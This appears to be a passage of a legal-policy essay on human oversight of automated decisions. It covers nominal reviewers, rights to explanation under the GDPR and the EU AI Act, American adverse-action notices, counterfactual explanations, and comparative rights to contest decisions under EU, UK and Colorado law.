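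Law can also encourage a human presence in three ways. First, it can exempt systems from stricter rules if a person is involved. Medical software that only advises a professional, who can review the basis for its advice, may not have to go through the approval process for medical devices. The developers of Sepsis Watch, a hospital warning system at Duke University, worked with regulators to make sure it qualified for this exemption. The loophole for nominal reviewers in Article 22 of the GDPR works similarly.

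Liability also gives developers a reason to leave the final word to doctors. If a doctor follows a program's wrong diagnosis, a court is more likely to hold the doctor liable than the developer. The eye-screening program IDx-DR, one of the few systems that diagnose without a doctor, carries malpractice insurance for that reason. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), the EU's proposed AI liability directive excluded systems in which a human played a role. This would have created a similar incentive, but the directive was withdrawn.

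The third is protection from challenge. In 2017, a federal court in Texas sided with Houston teachers who argued that they had no fair way to contest performance scores calculated by a secret formula. Successful American challenges to government algorithms have mostly been about unfair procedures like this, and they are harder to win if an official took part in the decision. A school district might have been in a stronger position if a principal had confirmed each score, even if the principal understood the formula no better than the teachers did.

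In other areas, the law discourages human involvement, often by not requiring it. YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020, 5.7 million of them after automated flagging, and no rule required it to pay people to look at each one. Company directors' duties to shareholders also discourage human involvement, and a future standard of care that only a machine can meet could do the same.

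Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for cases where a person does little more than rubber-stamp the output of an otherwise automated system. He proposes seven signs of it. Reviewers lack enough time, qualifications, support or information. They have to adapt to a system that should be designed around them. They rarely disagree with it. They also carry a great deal of liability, which suggests that the organisation put them there to take the blame.

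Heavy liability alone is weak evidence that a reviewer is a rubber stamp, and so is rarely disagreeing with the system. Surgeons are heavily liable but aren't seen as rubber stamps, so liability is suspicious mainly when the reviewer has little time or authority. How much time and information reviewers have is a better test, and an outsider can check it. European border guards, for example, have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner wants the rules for full automation to cover quasi-automated systems too, so that companies would gain nothing by hiring people just to sign off on decisions. He also wants a person's liability to increase with their actual control over the decision.

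### When a named professional should answer

That last principle also supports holding some reviewers responsible. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision may legitimately be held responsible for it. A consultant who orders her own tests, examines the patient and then follows a program's advice has made a medical decision, and it would be odd to excuse her because her decision matched the advice. Elish also thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since society cannot hold a machine accountable in the same way.

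One reviewer who is responsible for a decision can protect the people it affects better than a group of managers and suppliers who can each blame someone else. When the reviewer is a doctor, patients know whom to question. She could lose her licence, and she can refuse to use a program she distrusts, with a professional body to support her. A junior benefits clerk who refused to sign would probably just be replaced. A grander title or a training certificate would not change that, but the power to stop the program after a run of wrongly refused claims might.

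Under the "just culture" rule in a 2014 EU aviation regulation, front-line staff should not be punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. An agency that adopted this rule could still discipline a clerk who had plenty of time and approved 500 refusals without opening a file. A clerk who missed a payslip when allowed only two minutes per case could report the mistake without being punished, and managers would then have a record that two minutes was too short.

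## What explanation is a person owed?

People can hardly challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. An organisation can describe how its system works in general, or it can give the reasons for one decision. The invented benefits agency might tell all claimants that its program adds up the income employers report and refuses anyone above the legal limit. Or it might tell one claimant that it refused her because her former employer reported €3,100 for March.

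A claimant who left that job in February needs the reasons for her own refusal to see which record is false, because the general description would be the same if the record were correct. But she needs the general description to challenge a rule itself. If the program counts repaid travel expenses as income, for example, she can't object until she knows that it does.

With a program this simple, anyone who has the general description and the claimant's data can work out the reasons for a decision. For a credit score built from forty factors, the company would also have to disclose how much each factor counts.

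### The dispute over the GDPR

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions without waiting for a request. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 gives people the same information on request. All three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but none mentions an explanation of a decision. Only recital 71, in the law's preamble, lists such an explanation among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no right by itself, and the binding list of safeguards in Article 22(3) does not include an explanation.

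In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded from this that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a specific decision. Lawmakers had considered putting one in the binding text but moved it to the preamble. Articles 13 and 14 also apply when an organisation obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything, so the information they require can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and Wachter and colleagues interpreted them the same way.

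Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it. Because that person has a right to contest the decision, the information must be useful for contesting it. Selbst and Powles also doubted that explaining the system can be neatly separated from explaining the decision, since a good enough account of a system, together with the data, shows why it produced a particular output.

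Wachter and colleagues had the better argument about the drafting history. Their reading of Article 15 was weaker, because people can use that article after a decision, when there is something specific to explain. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes how regulators meanwhile raised the standard even for general descriptions. In March 2022 the Swedish authority fined the payment company Klarna. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data behind its credit decisions, but the authority wanted it to also disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal.

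### The woman who could not get a €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the main question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) to refuse a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. When CK asked how D&B had assessed her, she received a score that suggested very good credit and a statement that D&B had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". This information could not explain the refusal.

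An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that D&B had not explained enough. D&B gave no further explanation, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that D&B had already complied. CK sued again. The Vienna court hearing the case appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to tell her, then asked the CJEU whether the law required that much.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand, even if its system is complicated. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. The judgment requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. The court's non-binding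 press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used".

D&B had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide in advance that trade secrets always override a person's right of access. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

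The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned much as Selbst and Powles do, basing the right on what people need in order to contest a decision. But the ruling came more than five years after CK had won in Austria, in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year. It also applies only when a decision is solely automated. Mike reports that national courts disagree about whether Article 15 gives people a right to such information in other cases. Where courts hold that it doesn't, a bank could avoid explaining its score by having a clerk genuinely consider each application.

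### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act partly fills this gap, because Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a system. It applies to nearly all the high-risk uses in Annex III. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer owes them "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Privacy Laws & Business (2025) describes Article 86 as narrower than Article 15 of the GDPR. It does cover fewer kinds of system, because the AI Act leaves out simple rule-based programs, to which the GDPR also applies.

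Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the deployer, who may know little about the system. An employer could truthfully explain that the software ranked an applicant 340th and that recruiters read only the first fifty applications. This describes the software's role, but the applicant still doesn't know why she came 340th. The courts will have to decide how much more the "main elements of the decision" include.

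It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply, because the AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027. The delay also covers the duty of some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, according to Monterie (2026), in *AP waarschuwt*, but not the whole Act. Transparency rules for certain systems have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan*, by the Dutch computer users' association HCC. A rejected applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies because it is in a different chapter from the duties on developers and deployers. The employer would reply that the article covers only high-risk systems and that the rules for those have not begun. Until a court decides, applicants would be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027.

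People have already tried to use Article 86. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian case in which a phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that Article 86 entitled him to an explanation of how the company's software had calculated them. The Bulgarian court sent the CJEU 17 questions, including whether judges may demand the source code. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither this case nor another pending one could yet succeed under Article 86, and that both had problems besides timing. One difficulty is that Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which does not include phone billing.

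People who lose a social media account in the EU have a separate right to a statement of reasons. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give one when they restrict an account for breaking the law or their terms. The platform owes the statement whether a person or a program made the decision, and must disclose any part that software played.

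### American adverse-action notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice within 30 days. The notice must state the specific reasons or explain how to get them. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant's score was too low or that the application did not meet its internal standards. The duty is the same whether a clerk or a program made the decision, so it does not depend on whether a human reviewer had any real influence.

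Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with credit would puzzle the applicant. More than four reasons are unlikely to help, according to the commentary. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can therefore consist of two short phrases, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "length of employment", and no figures.

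Regulation B has no exception for complex models. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, warned lenders not to use an algorithm so complex that they could not give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that they could not just tick the nearest item on the government's sample form. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to write more than "purchasing history". Later leaders of the bureau can withdraw such guidance, but the Act and the regulation would still require specific reasons.

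According to Mondaq, more American duties to explain automated decisions take effect in 2027, under laws in Colorado and Connecticut and rules in California. The Colorado and Connecticut laws can apply even when a person has genuinely reviewed the system's output, as long as that output materially influenced the decision.

### "With an income of €2,700, we would have accepted you"

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it for automated decisions in 2017, partly because a company can give one without disclosing its model. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept such an explanation as sufficiently clear. Many companies will probably choose it for that reason.

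Suppose a European bank scores loan applications with the formula in this table and accepts anyone with at least 250 points. An applicant called Lena gets 220.

| | Rule | Lena | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | The same for everyone | – | 100 |
| Monthly income | 10 points per €100 | €2,400 | 240 |
| Existing debt | Minus 20 points per €1,000 | €4,000 | −80 |
| Postcode | Minus 40 points in listed areas | Listed | −40 |
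| Total | | | 220 |

Lena is 30 points short. The bank writes to her: "With an income of €2,700, we would have accepted you." That is true because another €300 a month adds 30 points.

She can use the sentence without understanding the formula. If her payslip shows €2,750, she knows that the bank has the wrong figure and can prove it. If the bank's figure is right, she knows how far she was from being accepted and can apply again after a pay rise.

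But the bank could have given other, equally true explanations. It would have accepted Lena if she had owed €2,500 instead of €4,000, or if she had earned €2,500 and owed €3,000. It would also have accepted her if she had lived outside the listed areas with the same income and debt, because she would have had 260 points. If most people in those areas belong to one ethnic minority, the postcode rule may be unlawful discrimination, which Lena cannot discover from a letter about her income.

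The letter can hide other mistakes too. Perhaps Lena repaid €1,500 of her debt last year and the bank's records are out of date. With the right figure she would have reached 250 points, but the letter gives her no reason to check the bank's record of her debts. Or perhaps the bank's management approved a cut-off of 220 and somebody typed 250. The letter then correctly describes what the program would have done, and she would have to see the bank's policy to learn that the program was set up wrongly.

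The advice may also fail, because it works only if nothing else changes. A new job with a higher salary could lower her score if the model gives points for long employment, and the bank might raise its cut-off before she applies again.

A counterfactual explanation can expose an unlawful criterion when it mentions that criterion. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man whose loan application an automated system had rejected. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. If the explanation had mentioned only his income, he might never have suspected discrimination.

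### When the other side chooses the explanation

Even if a bank gives the counterfactual that requires the smallest change, the bank still decides which change is smallest, for example whether €300 more income is a smaller change than €1,500 less debt.

Lists of reasons have a similar problem. The commentary on Regulation B accepts two ways to find the main reasons for a low score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or for all applicants. Suppose an American lender used the formula that rejected Lena, with these invented averages.

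| | Lena | Just passed | Difference | All applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 240 | 210 | +30 | 300 | −60 |
| Debt | −80 | −50 | −30 | −60 | −20 |
| Postcode | −40 | −10 | −30 | −10 | −30 |
| Total, with starting points | 220 | 250 | −30 | 330 | −110 |

Lena's income is the main reason for her refusal when she is compared with all applicants, but it isn't a reason at all when she is compared with those who just passed, because she earns more than they do. Her data and the formula are the same in both comparisons. Her postcode counts against her in both, so the American rule against leaving out principal reasons would probably lead to its disclosure, whereas the European bank's sentence about income did not disclose it.

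The ambiguity is greater in complex models. Companies usually explain these with post-hoc methods, the best known being SHAP and LIME, which take an output and estimate how much each factor contributed to it. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, points out that these methods only approximate what a model did and become less reliable as models get more complex. SHAP also needs a set of people for comparison. For a formula as simple as the bank's, it does essentially the same subtraction as the table, so its answer can also change depending on whom the bank includes in that set.

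Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for disputes. An engineer looking for faults in her own model has no reason to fool herself, but a bank and a rejected applicant have opposed interests, and the bank chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group. Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision, and usually no agreed fact shows which is right. The bank can therefore pick the explanation that is hardest to challenge without writing anything false. The applicant cannot check that explanation without access to the model, and an expert with access can test the model directly and hardly needs the bank's explanation.

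This argument is a strong objection to treating explanations as proof that a decision was lawful, but a weaker one to using them to find mistakes in the data. Even a bank that chose its wording to discourage Lena would have to tell her truthfully what income figure it used, and she could compare that figure with her payslip.

### The Dutch regulator's draft on opaque models

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on the right to an explanation. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations would always have to give a general explanation, usually before the decision. On request, they would also have to explain the specific decision, including the data they used, the weight each factor had in that decision, and intermediate steps such as scores. The single sentence about income from Lena's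 bank would not comply.

The authority also wants plain wording. PPC Land quotes an example of what to avoid, a letter that attributes a refusal to a high value for "FEAT_1_V.0.1".

The authority accepts methods like SHAP and counterfactuals for models of medium complexity. But it cites a study in which no available method explained decisions completely enough for people to check them, so organisations may have to add information. For the most opaque models, it knows of no method good enough. Before using such a model, an organisation would have to establish whether it could explain the decisions at all.

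A language model's explanation of its decision may not describe how it reached that decision. A model asked for the square root of 9 may answer 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but does not describe how the model arrived at it. Likewise, a model that rejected a loan application could write a sensible paragraph about the applicant's debts even if something else had determined the result.

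Mondaq's article calls this one of the strictest positions so far and concludes that organisations may find it practically impossible to use an opaque language model lawfully for such decisions. It adds that the laws generally do not require perfect explanations, and that a company can still describe its data, policies, tests and controls. But a rejected applicant who wants to know what went wrong in her own case would learn little from such a general description.

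The CJEU has ruled that police may not use self-learning systems to pick out airline passengers under the EU's passenger data law, according to Privacy Laws & Business. Nobody could tell why such a system had flagged someone, so that person could not defend themselves properly. The ruling depended partly on the law's requirement that criteria be set in advance, but the concern about a fair defence applies to loans and benefits too.

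One solution is to use only models that people can follow. Douglas would limit fully automated decisions to these, although he expects some loss of accuracy. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also wants such models for high-stakes decisions, but she disputes that they are generally less accurate on the kind of data in a credit file or benefit claim. If Rudin is right, a bank loses little accuracy by using such a model, but if Douglas is right, that choice will cause it to wrongly refuse some people.

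The Dutch guidance was apparently still a draft in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 26 May, and the authority promised a final version "later this year", according to CPDP's conference workshop announcement, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. Even the final version would be the authority's interpretation of the GDPR, and a court could disagree with it.

### What disclosure would help?

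The expert in CK's case listed information that would solve much of the problem. D&B would have to give her the data it used, the formula, the points she received for each factor, and the ranges within which everyone receives the same points. To let her check that this information was genuine, D&B would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

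With that information, Lena would see both the outdated debt and the 40 points she lost for her postcode. The CJEU did not require companies to give all of this to every applicant, and a formula alone would not satisfy the court. But a bank could put a short explanation first and attach the table of points for anyone who wanted to check it. It could also let applicants choose their own counterfactuals by changing the figures in an online form and seeing what the program would decide. They could not test facts the bank left out of the form.

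Companies have two serious objections to full disclosure. Competitors could copy a valuable model, and people could learn to cheat. An honest applicant cannot easily change her income, but a fraudster who knows which transactions trigger a check can avoid them. The Dutch draft would let organisations limit an explanation if they can show a concrete risk of this kind. They would still have to explain as much as possible and tell the person that they had withheld something. The CJEU's answer to trade secrets seems sensible, since a regulator or court can examine the model without publishing it. This protects applicants only if somebody complains and the regulator has enough staff to examine the model.

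Some failures would remain hidden even if Lena received everything about her own case. Finding the mistyped cut-off requires comparing the program with the policy that management approved, and showing that the postcode rule disadvantages a minority requires comparing the bank's acceptance rates for different groups. A regulator can demand the records needed for these comparisons, and a court hearing a damages claim can sometimes order a company to produce them. People can also pool what they each learn. Sterling reports that French drivers' attempts to obtain data about such decisions eventually led to the Dutch fine against Uber.

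## What right does a person have to contest a decision?

Once the benefits claimant knows that her former employer wrongly reported income for March, she still needs several things to get the refusal reversed. The agency must show her the employer's record and tell her that she can challenge the refusal. She must be able to add evidence, such as the letter that ended her job in February. Someone with the power to change the outcome has to read that letter, because running the program again on the same false figure would produce the same refusal. The agency also needs a deadline for answering, since an answer after eight months may come after she has been evicted. If she wins, the agency must pay her the benefits she missed and correct its record, or the program may refuse her again next month.

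Ideally, the agency would also suspend the decision while it looks into the complaint. This helps people who already have something to lose, such as a monthly benefit, a job or an account. It does little for new applicants, because suspending the refusal of a loan would mean lending the money before deciding whether to approve the loan.

### What due process requires

Most of this list is older than automated decisions. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had to hold a hearing before it stopped someone's welfare payments. Recipients had to get notice of the reasons and a chance to present evidence and question witnesses. An impartial official then had to decide based only on the law and the evidence from the hearing. The court reasoned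 that people wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while they waited.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court declined to require a hearing before the government stops someone's disability benefits. A state agency had looked at George Eldridge's medical reports, told him by letter that he no longer seemed to be disabled, and invited him to reply in writing. He disputed one point, and the government stopped his payments. He could still have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but he argued that the hearing had to come first.

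The court weighed three factors that American judges still use to decide how much procedure a person is due:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong result, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost

All three counted against Eldridge. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the court expected a mistaken cut to do less harm than in *Goldberg*. An oral hearing would not improve decisions much, because they rested largely on doctors' written reports. A hearing before every cut would also be expensive. Justice William Brennan dissented, noting that the Eldridges had apparently lost their home and furniture and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

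The second factor concerns error rates. In the invented benefits agency, one refusal in five is wrong, compared with one approval in eighty, which is a strong argument for more procedure after a refusal. But due process might not protect the agency's new claimants, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether it covers people who apply for a benefit as well as those who already receive one.

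In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that automation had undermined these protections. One of her main examples was Colorado's benefits system, whose programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into the software. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to women with breast cancer because of income and asset limits that no law contained. A hearing about one patient's income could not easily expose such a mistake, because the income figure was correct. The programmers had in effect changed the law without the public notice and comment that a new regulation requires.

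Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that a claimant can find out which rule the program applied. She also proposed that officials who hear appeals learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they relied on the computer's output. She argued that courts should count the costs in *Mathews* differently when software makes the decision. Suppose an expert charges €50,000 to examine the agency's program, which is out of proportion to one claimant's benefit of €6,000. But if the expert finds that the program wrongly counts repaid travel expenses as income, and the agency has refused 1,500 people because of this error, the examination costs about €33 for each of them.

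The 1,500 benefit only if the agency then corrects the program and reopens their cases. It could instead pay only the claimant who complained and leave the rule in place.

### Procedure and grounds

Due process binds only the state, so it does not help people against a bank, an employer or Meta. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a right that draws on due process but also covers decisions by private organizations. They sort existing schemes by how precisely the law specifies the procedure for a challenge, and by whether it also specifies the grounds on which one can succeed.

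Under American law, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a credit card charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever comes first. Meanwhile, it may not try to collect the disputed amount. The law lists what counts as a billing error, including a charge for goods that never arrived.

The EU's right to have personal data erased, which people use to get old search results about themselves removed, specifies grounds but leaves the procedure mostly to companies like Google. When a website takes material down after a copyright complaint, American law instead specifies a procedure for contesting the removal, in which nobody decides who is right. If the person who uploaded the material objects in the proper form, the site restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues.

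Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right "to obtain human intervention", to express their point of view and to contest the decision, but it does not describe the procedure or define what makes a decision wrong.

The lack of grounds matters most when the decision comes from a private company. The benefits claimant can point to the legal income limit, but Lena, the rejected loan applicant, has no legal right to a loan. If the bank's figures about her are correct, a reviewer can hear her objection to losing 40 points for her postcode and reply that this is the bank's policy. To challenge the policy itself, she would need another law, such as a ban on ethnic discrimination.

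### Five laws

The table compares Article 22(3) with four newer laws. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps like Uber, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act let people in the EU challenge a platform's decision to remove their posts or close their accounts.

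| | GDPR, Article 22(3) | UK Act | Colorado | Platform Work Directive | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, based on contract or consent | Solely automated | Any that a system materially influences | Any that a system takes or supports | Removals and account closures, whoever decides |
| Notice and reasons | Explanation on request | Information about the decision | The system's role, within 30 days | Written reasons for serious decisions, by the day they take effect | Statement of reasons |
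| Data | Access and correction under other articles | As in the GDPR | Access and correction, except for scores and predictions | Through the GDPR | Through the GDPR |
| Reviewer | A person at the company | A person at the company | A trained person with authority, if commercially reasonable | The platform | Qualified staff, then an outside body |
| Deadline | One month, extendable | One month, extendable | 45 days | Two weeks | None for the platform, normally 90 days for the outside body |
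| Suspension meanwhile | No | No | Where possible, in a draft of the rules | No | No |
| Can the person sue under it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, under national law | Yes |

The EU AI Act is not included here because it gives people the right to an explanation and the right to complain to an authority, but not the right to have a decision reviewed.

### Solely automated or merely influenced

Under the GDPR and the UK Act, a person has the right to contest a decision only if it was solely automated. Article 22 of the GDPR provides for human involvement before the decision or, under its exceptions, on request afterwards, but it never guarantees both. If a bank clerk genuinely considered Lena's application but followed a wrong score, Lena has no right under Article 22 to another review. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, add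 that nothing in the GDPR entitles her to know about the clerk.

Another gap concerns decisions by public agencies. When a national law authorises fully automated decisions, the GDPR requires "suitable" safeguards, but not specifically a right to contest. A person refused benefits would then depend on her country's rules on administrative appeals, which are often more detailed than the GDPR.

The UK now permits solely automated decisions much more widely. A company can rely on its "legitimate interests", a flexible legal basis that the EU does not accept for such decisions, if it informs people and lets them contest the result and obtain human review (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. In many cases, Britain has therefore replaced a check before the decision with review on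 request. If a program filters out a job applicant, a person reviews the decision only if the applicant asks, so it matters a great deal whether employers tell applicants that they can.

Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, looked at a selection of employers, found that many could do better, and called for more transparency and more consistent human involvement. The regulator expects employers to explain how candidates can challenge a decision, and considers a general reference to a supplier's privacy policy unlikely to be enough. Its guidance on automated decisions was a draft, open for comments until 29 May 2026.

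Colorado's law reaches further because it applies whenever a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Employers are not exempt even if a human reviews every output (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Colorado's Updated AI Law*, 2026). California's privacy rules, by contrast, exempt businesses whose reviewers are sufficiently involved.

The state's Department of Law adopted rules on 19 November that make this influence easier to prove. The rules presume that a score or ranking influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiter's newsletter that quotes the adopted text. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the person who decided had the time, expertise and authority to judge independently, and analysed substantial other information.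 Under Article 22, by contrast, the rejected applicant has to find out what happened inside the company.

This helps the 1,950 applicants whose applications a recruiter never reads because a program ranked them below the top fifty. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) uses a similar example, in which a manager mainly interviews the highest-scoring candidates, and concludes that the ranking may count as a material influence. If it does, the lower-ranked candidates could ask for a review.

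But the law excludes content moderation and fraud prevention, and its employment rules require an actual or possible employer-employee relationship, which probably excludes most Uber drivers. It also exempts most decisions by health-care providers and health insurers, and treats insurers subject to an existing Colorado statute as already in compliance. The law lists public benefits as a covered area, but the department wrote in October that the law does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Anyone wrongly refused benefits by the kind of system Citron described would therefore still have to rely on due process and ordinary appeals.

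The Platform Work Directive protects self-employed workers as well as employees, and covers decisions that an automated system merely supports. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, so it combines oversight beforehand with review afterwards. Under the Digital Services Act, a user can complain about a closed account whether software or an employee closed it, and does not have to prove which.

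### What may the person correct?

In Colorado, people can ask a company to correct false data it used in a decision against them. This right does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Lena could make a Colorado bank correct its outdated record of her debt, but not the score it calculated from that record. To change the outcome, she would also have to ask for human review.

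This limit is partly reasonable. A prediction that Lena has a 30 percent chance of missing a payment is not false just because she later pays on time. But a right to correct one's data does not help when a programming mistake made the score wrong.

People also need to know what to correct. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed requiring companies to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, any score involved, and any inferences they had drawn about the person. An employer that rejected someone because it inferred their social class from their job history and address would have had to say so. The October draft dropped the separate duty to disclose principal reasons. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the rules, the graduate student Kerry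 Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each decision. The law itself requires only a plain description of the decision and of the system's role in it.

### Who takes the second look?

A reviewer who looks only at the original output may repeat the original mistake. Colorado's law therefore defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant evidence, and understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also "not default to the system output". The adopted rules forbid using AI to assist in the review.

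An August draft, described by the law firm Duane Morris (2026), was more detailed. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or one of that person's subordinates. The company would have to protect reviewers from pressure and retaliation, and record when each review took place, what evidence the reviewer had, and why they confirmed or changed the outcome. If the records showed forty refusals confirmed in twenty minutes, the company would find it hard to defend those reviews as meaningful.

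The right is weakened because a Colorado company must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 200 of the 1,950 unread applicants asked for a review and each took half an hour, a single vacancy would require 100 hours of work, which a small employer could plausibly call unreasonable. The adopted rules put the burden of proof on the company, which needs specific evidence to justify a refusal, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The relevant factors include the harm to the person, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified staff. The October draft went further, presuming review to be reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as food, shelter or necessary medical care.

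Some cost limit is defensible, since American courts also weigh costs when they apply *Mathews* to government agencies. But in Colorado the company, not a court, first judges whether reviewing its own decision is worth the money.

Under Article 22(3), the reviewer also works for the organisation that made the decision. The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the reviewer must be able to change the outcome and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new submitted by the person contesting the decision. California requires something similar where a business offers a human appeal instead of an opt-out. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that a business doesn't have to offer either for some hiring and admissions systems, as long as it uses them solely to assess ability and they work without unlawful discrimination.

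Only the Digital Services Act gives people an outside reviewer. A user can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after the decision. The platform may not decide the complaint by software alone, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise it. Under Article 21, a user who is still dissatisfied, or who chooses not to complain to the platform, can take the case to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fees if it loses, and normally cannot recover its own costs from the user if it wins.

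If Athenia Rodney had lost her accounts in the EU, she could have told such a body that hackers had posted the material. But its decision would not have bound Meta, which only has to engage with the procedure in good faith. The smallest platforms are exempt from both articles.

### Waiting for an answer

A driver whose account is closed loses income every day, so a deadline can matter as much as the quality of the review. The Platform Work Directive requires the fastest response of the five laws. The platform must give a written answer to a request for review within two weeks. If it finds that its decision infringed the worker's rights, it must promptly correct the decision or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

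In Colorado, a company has 30 days after a decision to send its notice. If the person then requests a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. An applicant who learns of a rejection on day 30 and asks for a review the same day could wait until day 75. By then the employer has probably hired someone else, and none of the laws requires employers to keep a vacancy open.

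Under the August draft of Colorado's rules, companies also had to suspend an adverse outcome during the review where possible. The GDPR offers a limited substitute: people who dispute the accuracy of their data can require the organisation to stop most uses of them until it has checked them. This doesn't reverse a decision already taken, though it may prevent another one based on the same false record.

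Suspending every contested decision would create new risks. Meta, for example, would have to leave a fraudster's account open for as long as the fraudster kept appealing. The card-billing rule avoids much of this problem because the company only has to wait for its money. A benefits agency could do the same by not recovering an alleged overpayment until it had decided the appeal.

### When the company ignores the request

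People in the EU and the UK can complain to the data protection authority or go to court if a company ignores them. But in 2022 Lazcoz and de Hert called Article 22 an unenforceable "second-class right", like the 1995 rule it replaced, which authorities rarely enforced and companies easily circumvented. They wanted to require organisations to show that human intervention works, instead of leaving individuals to demand it.

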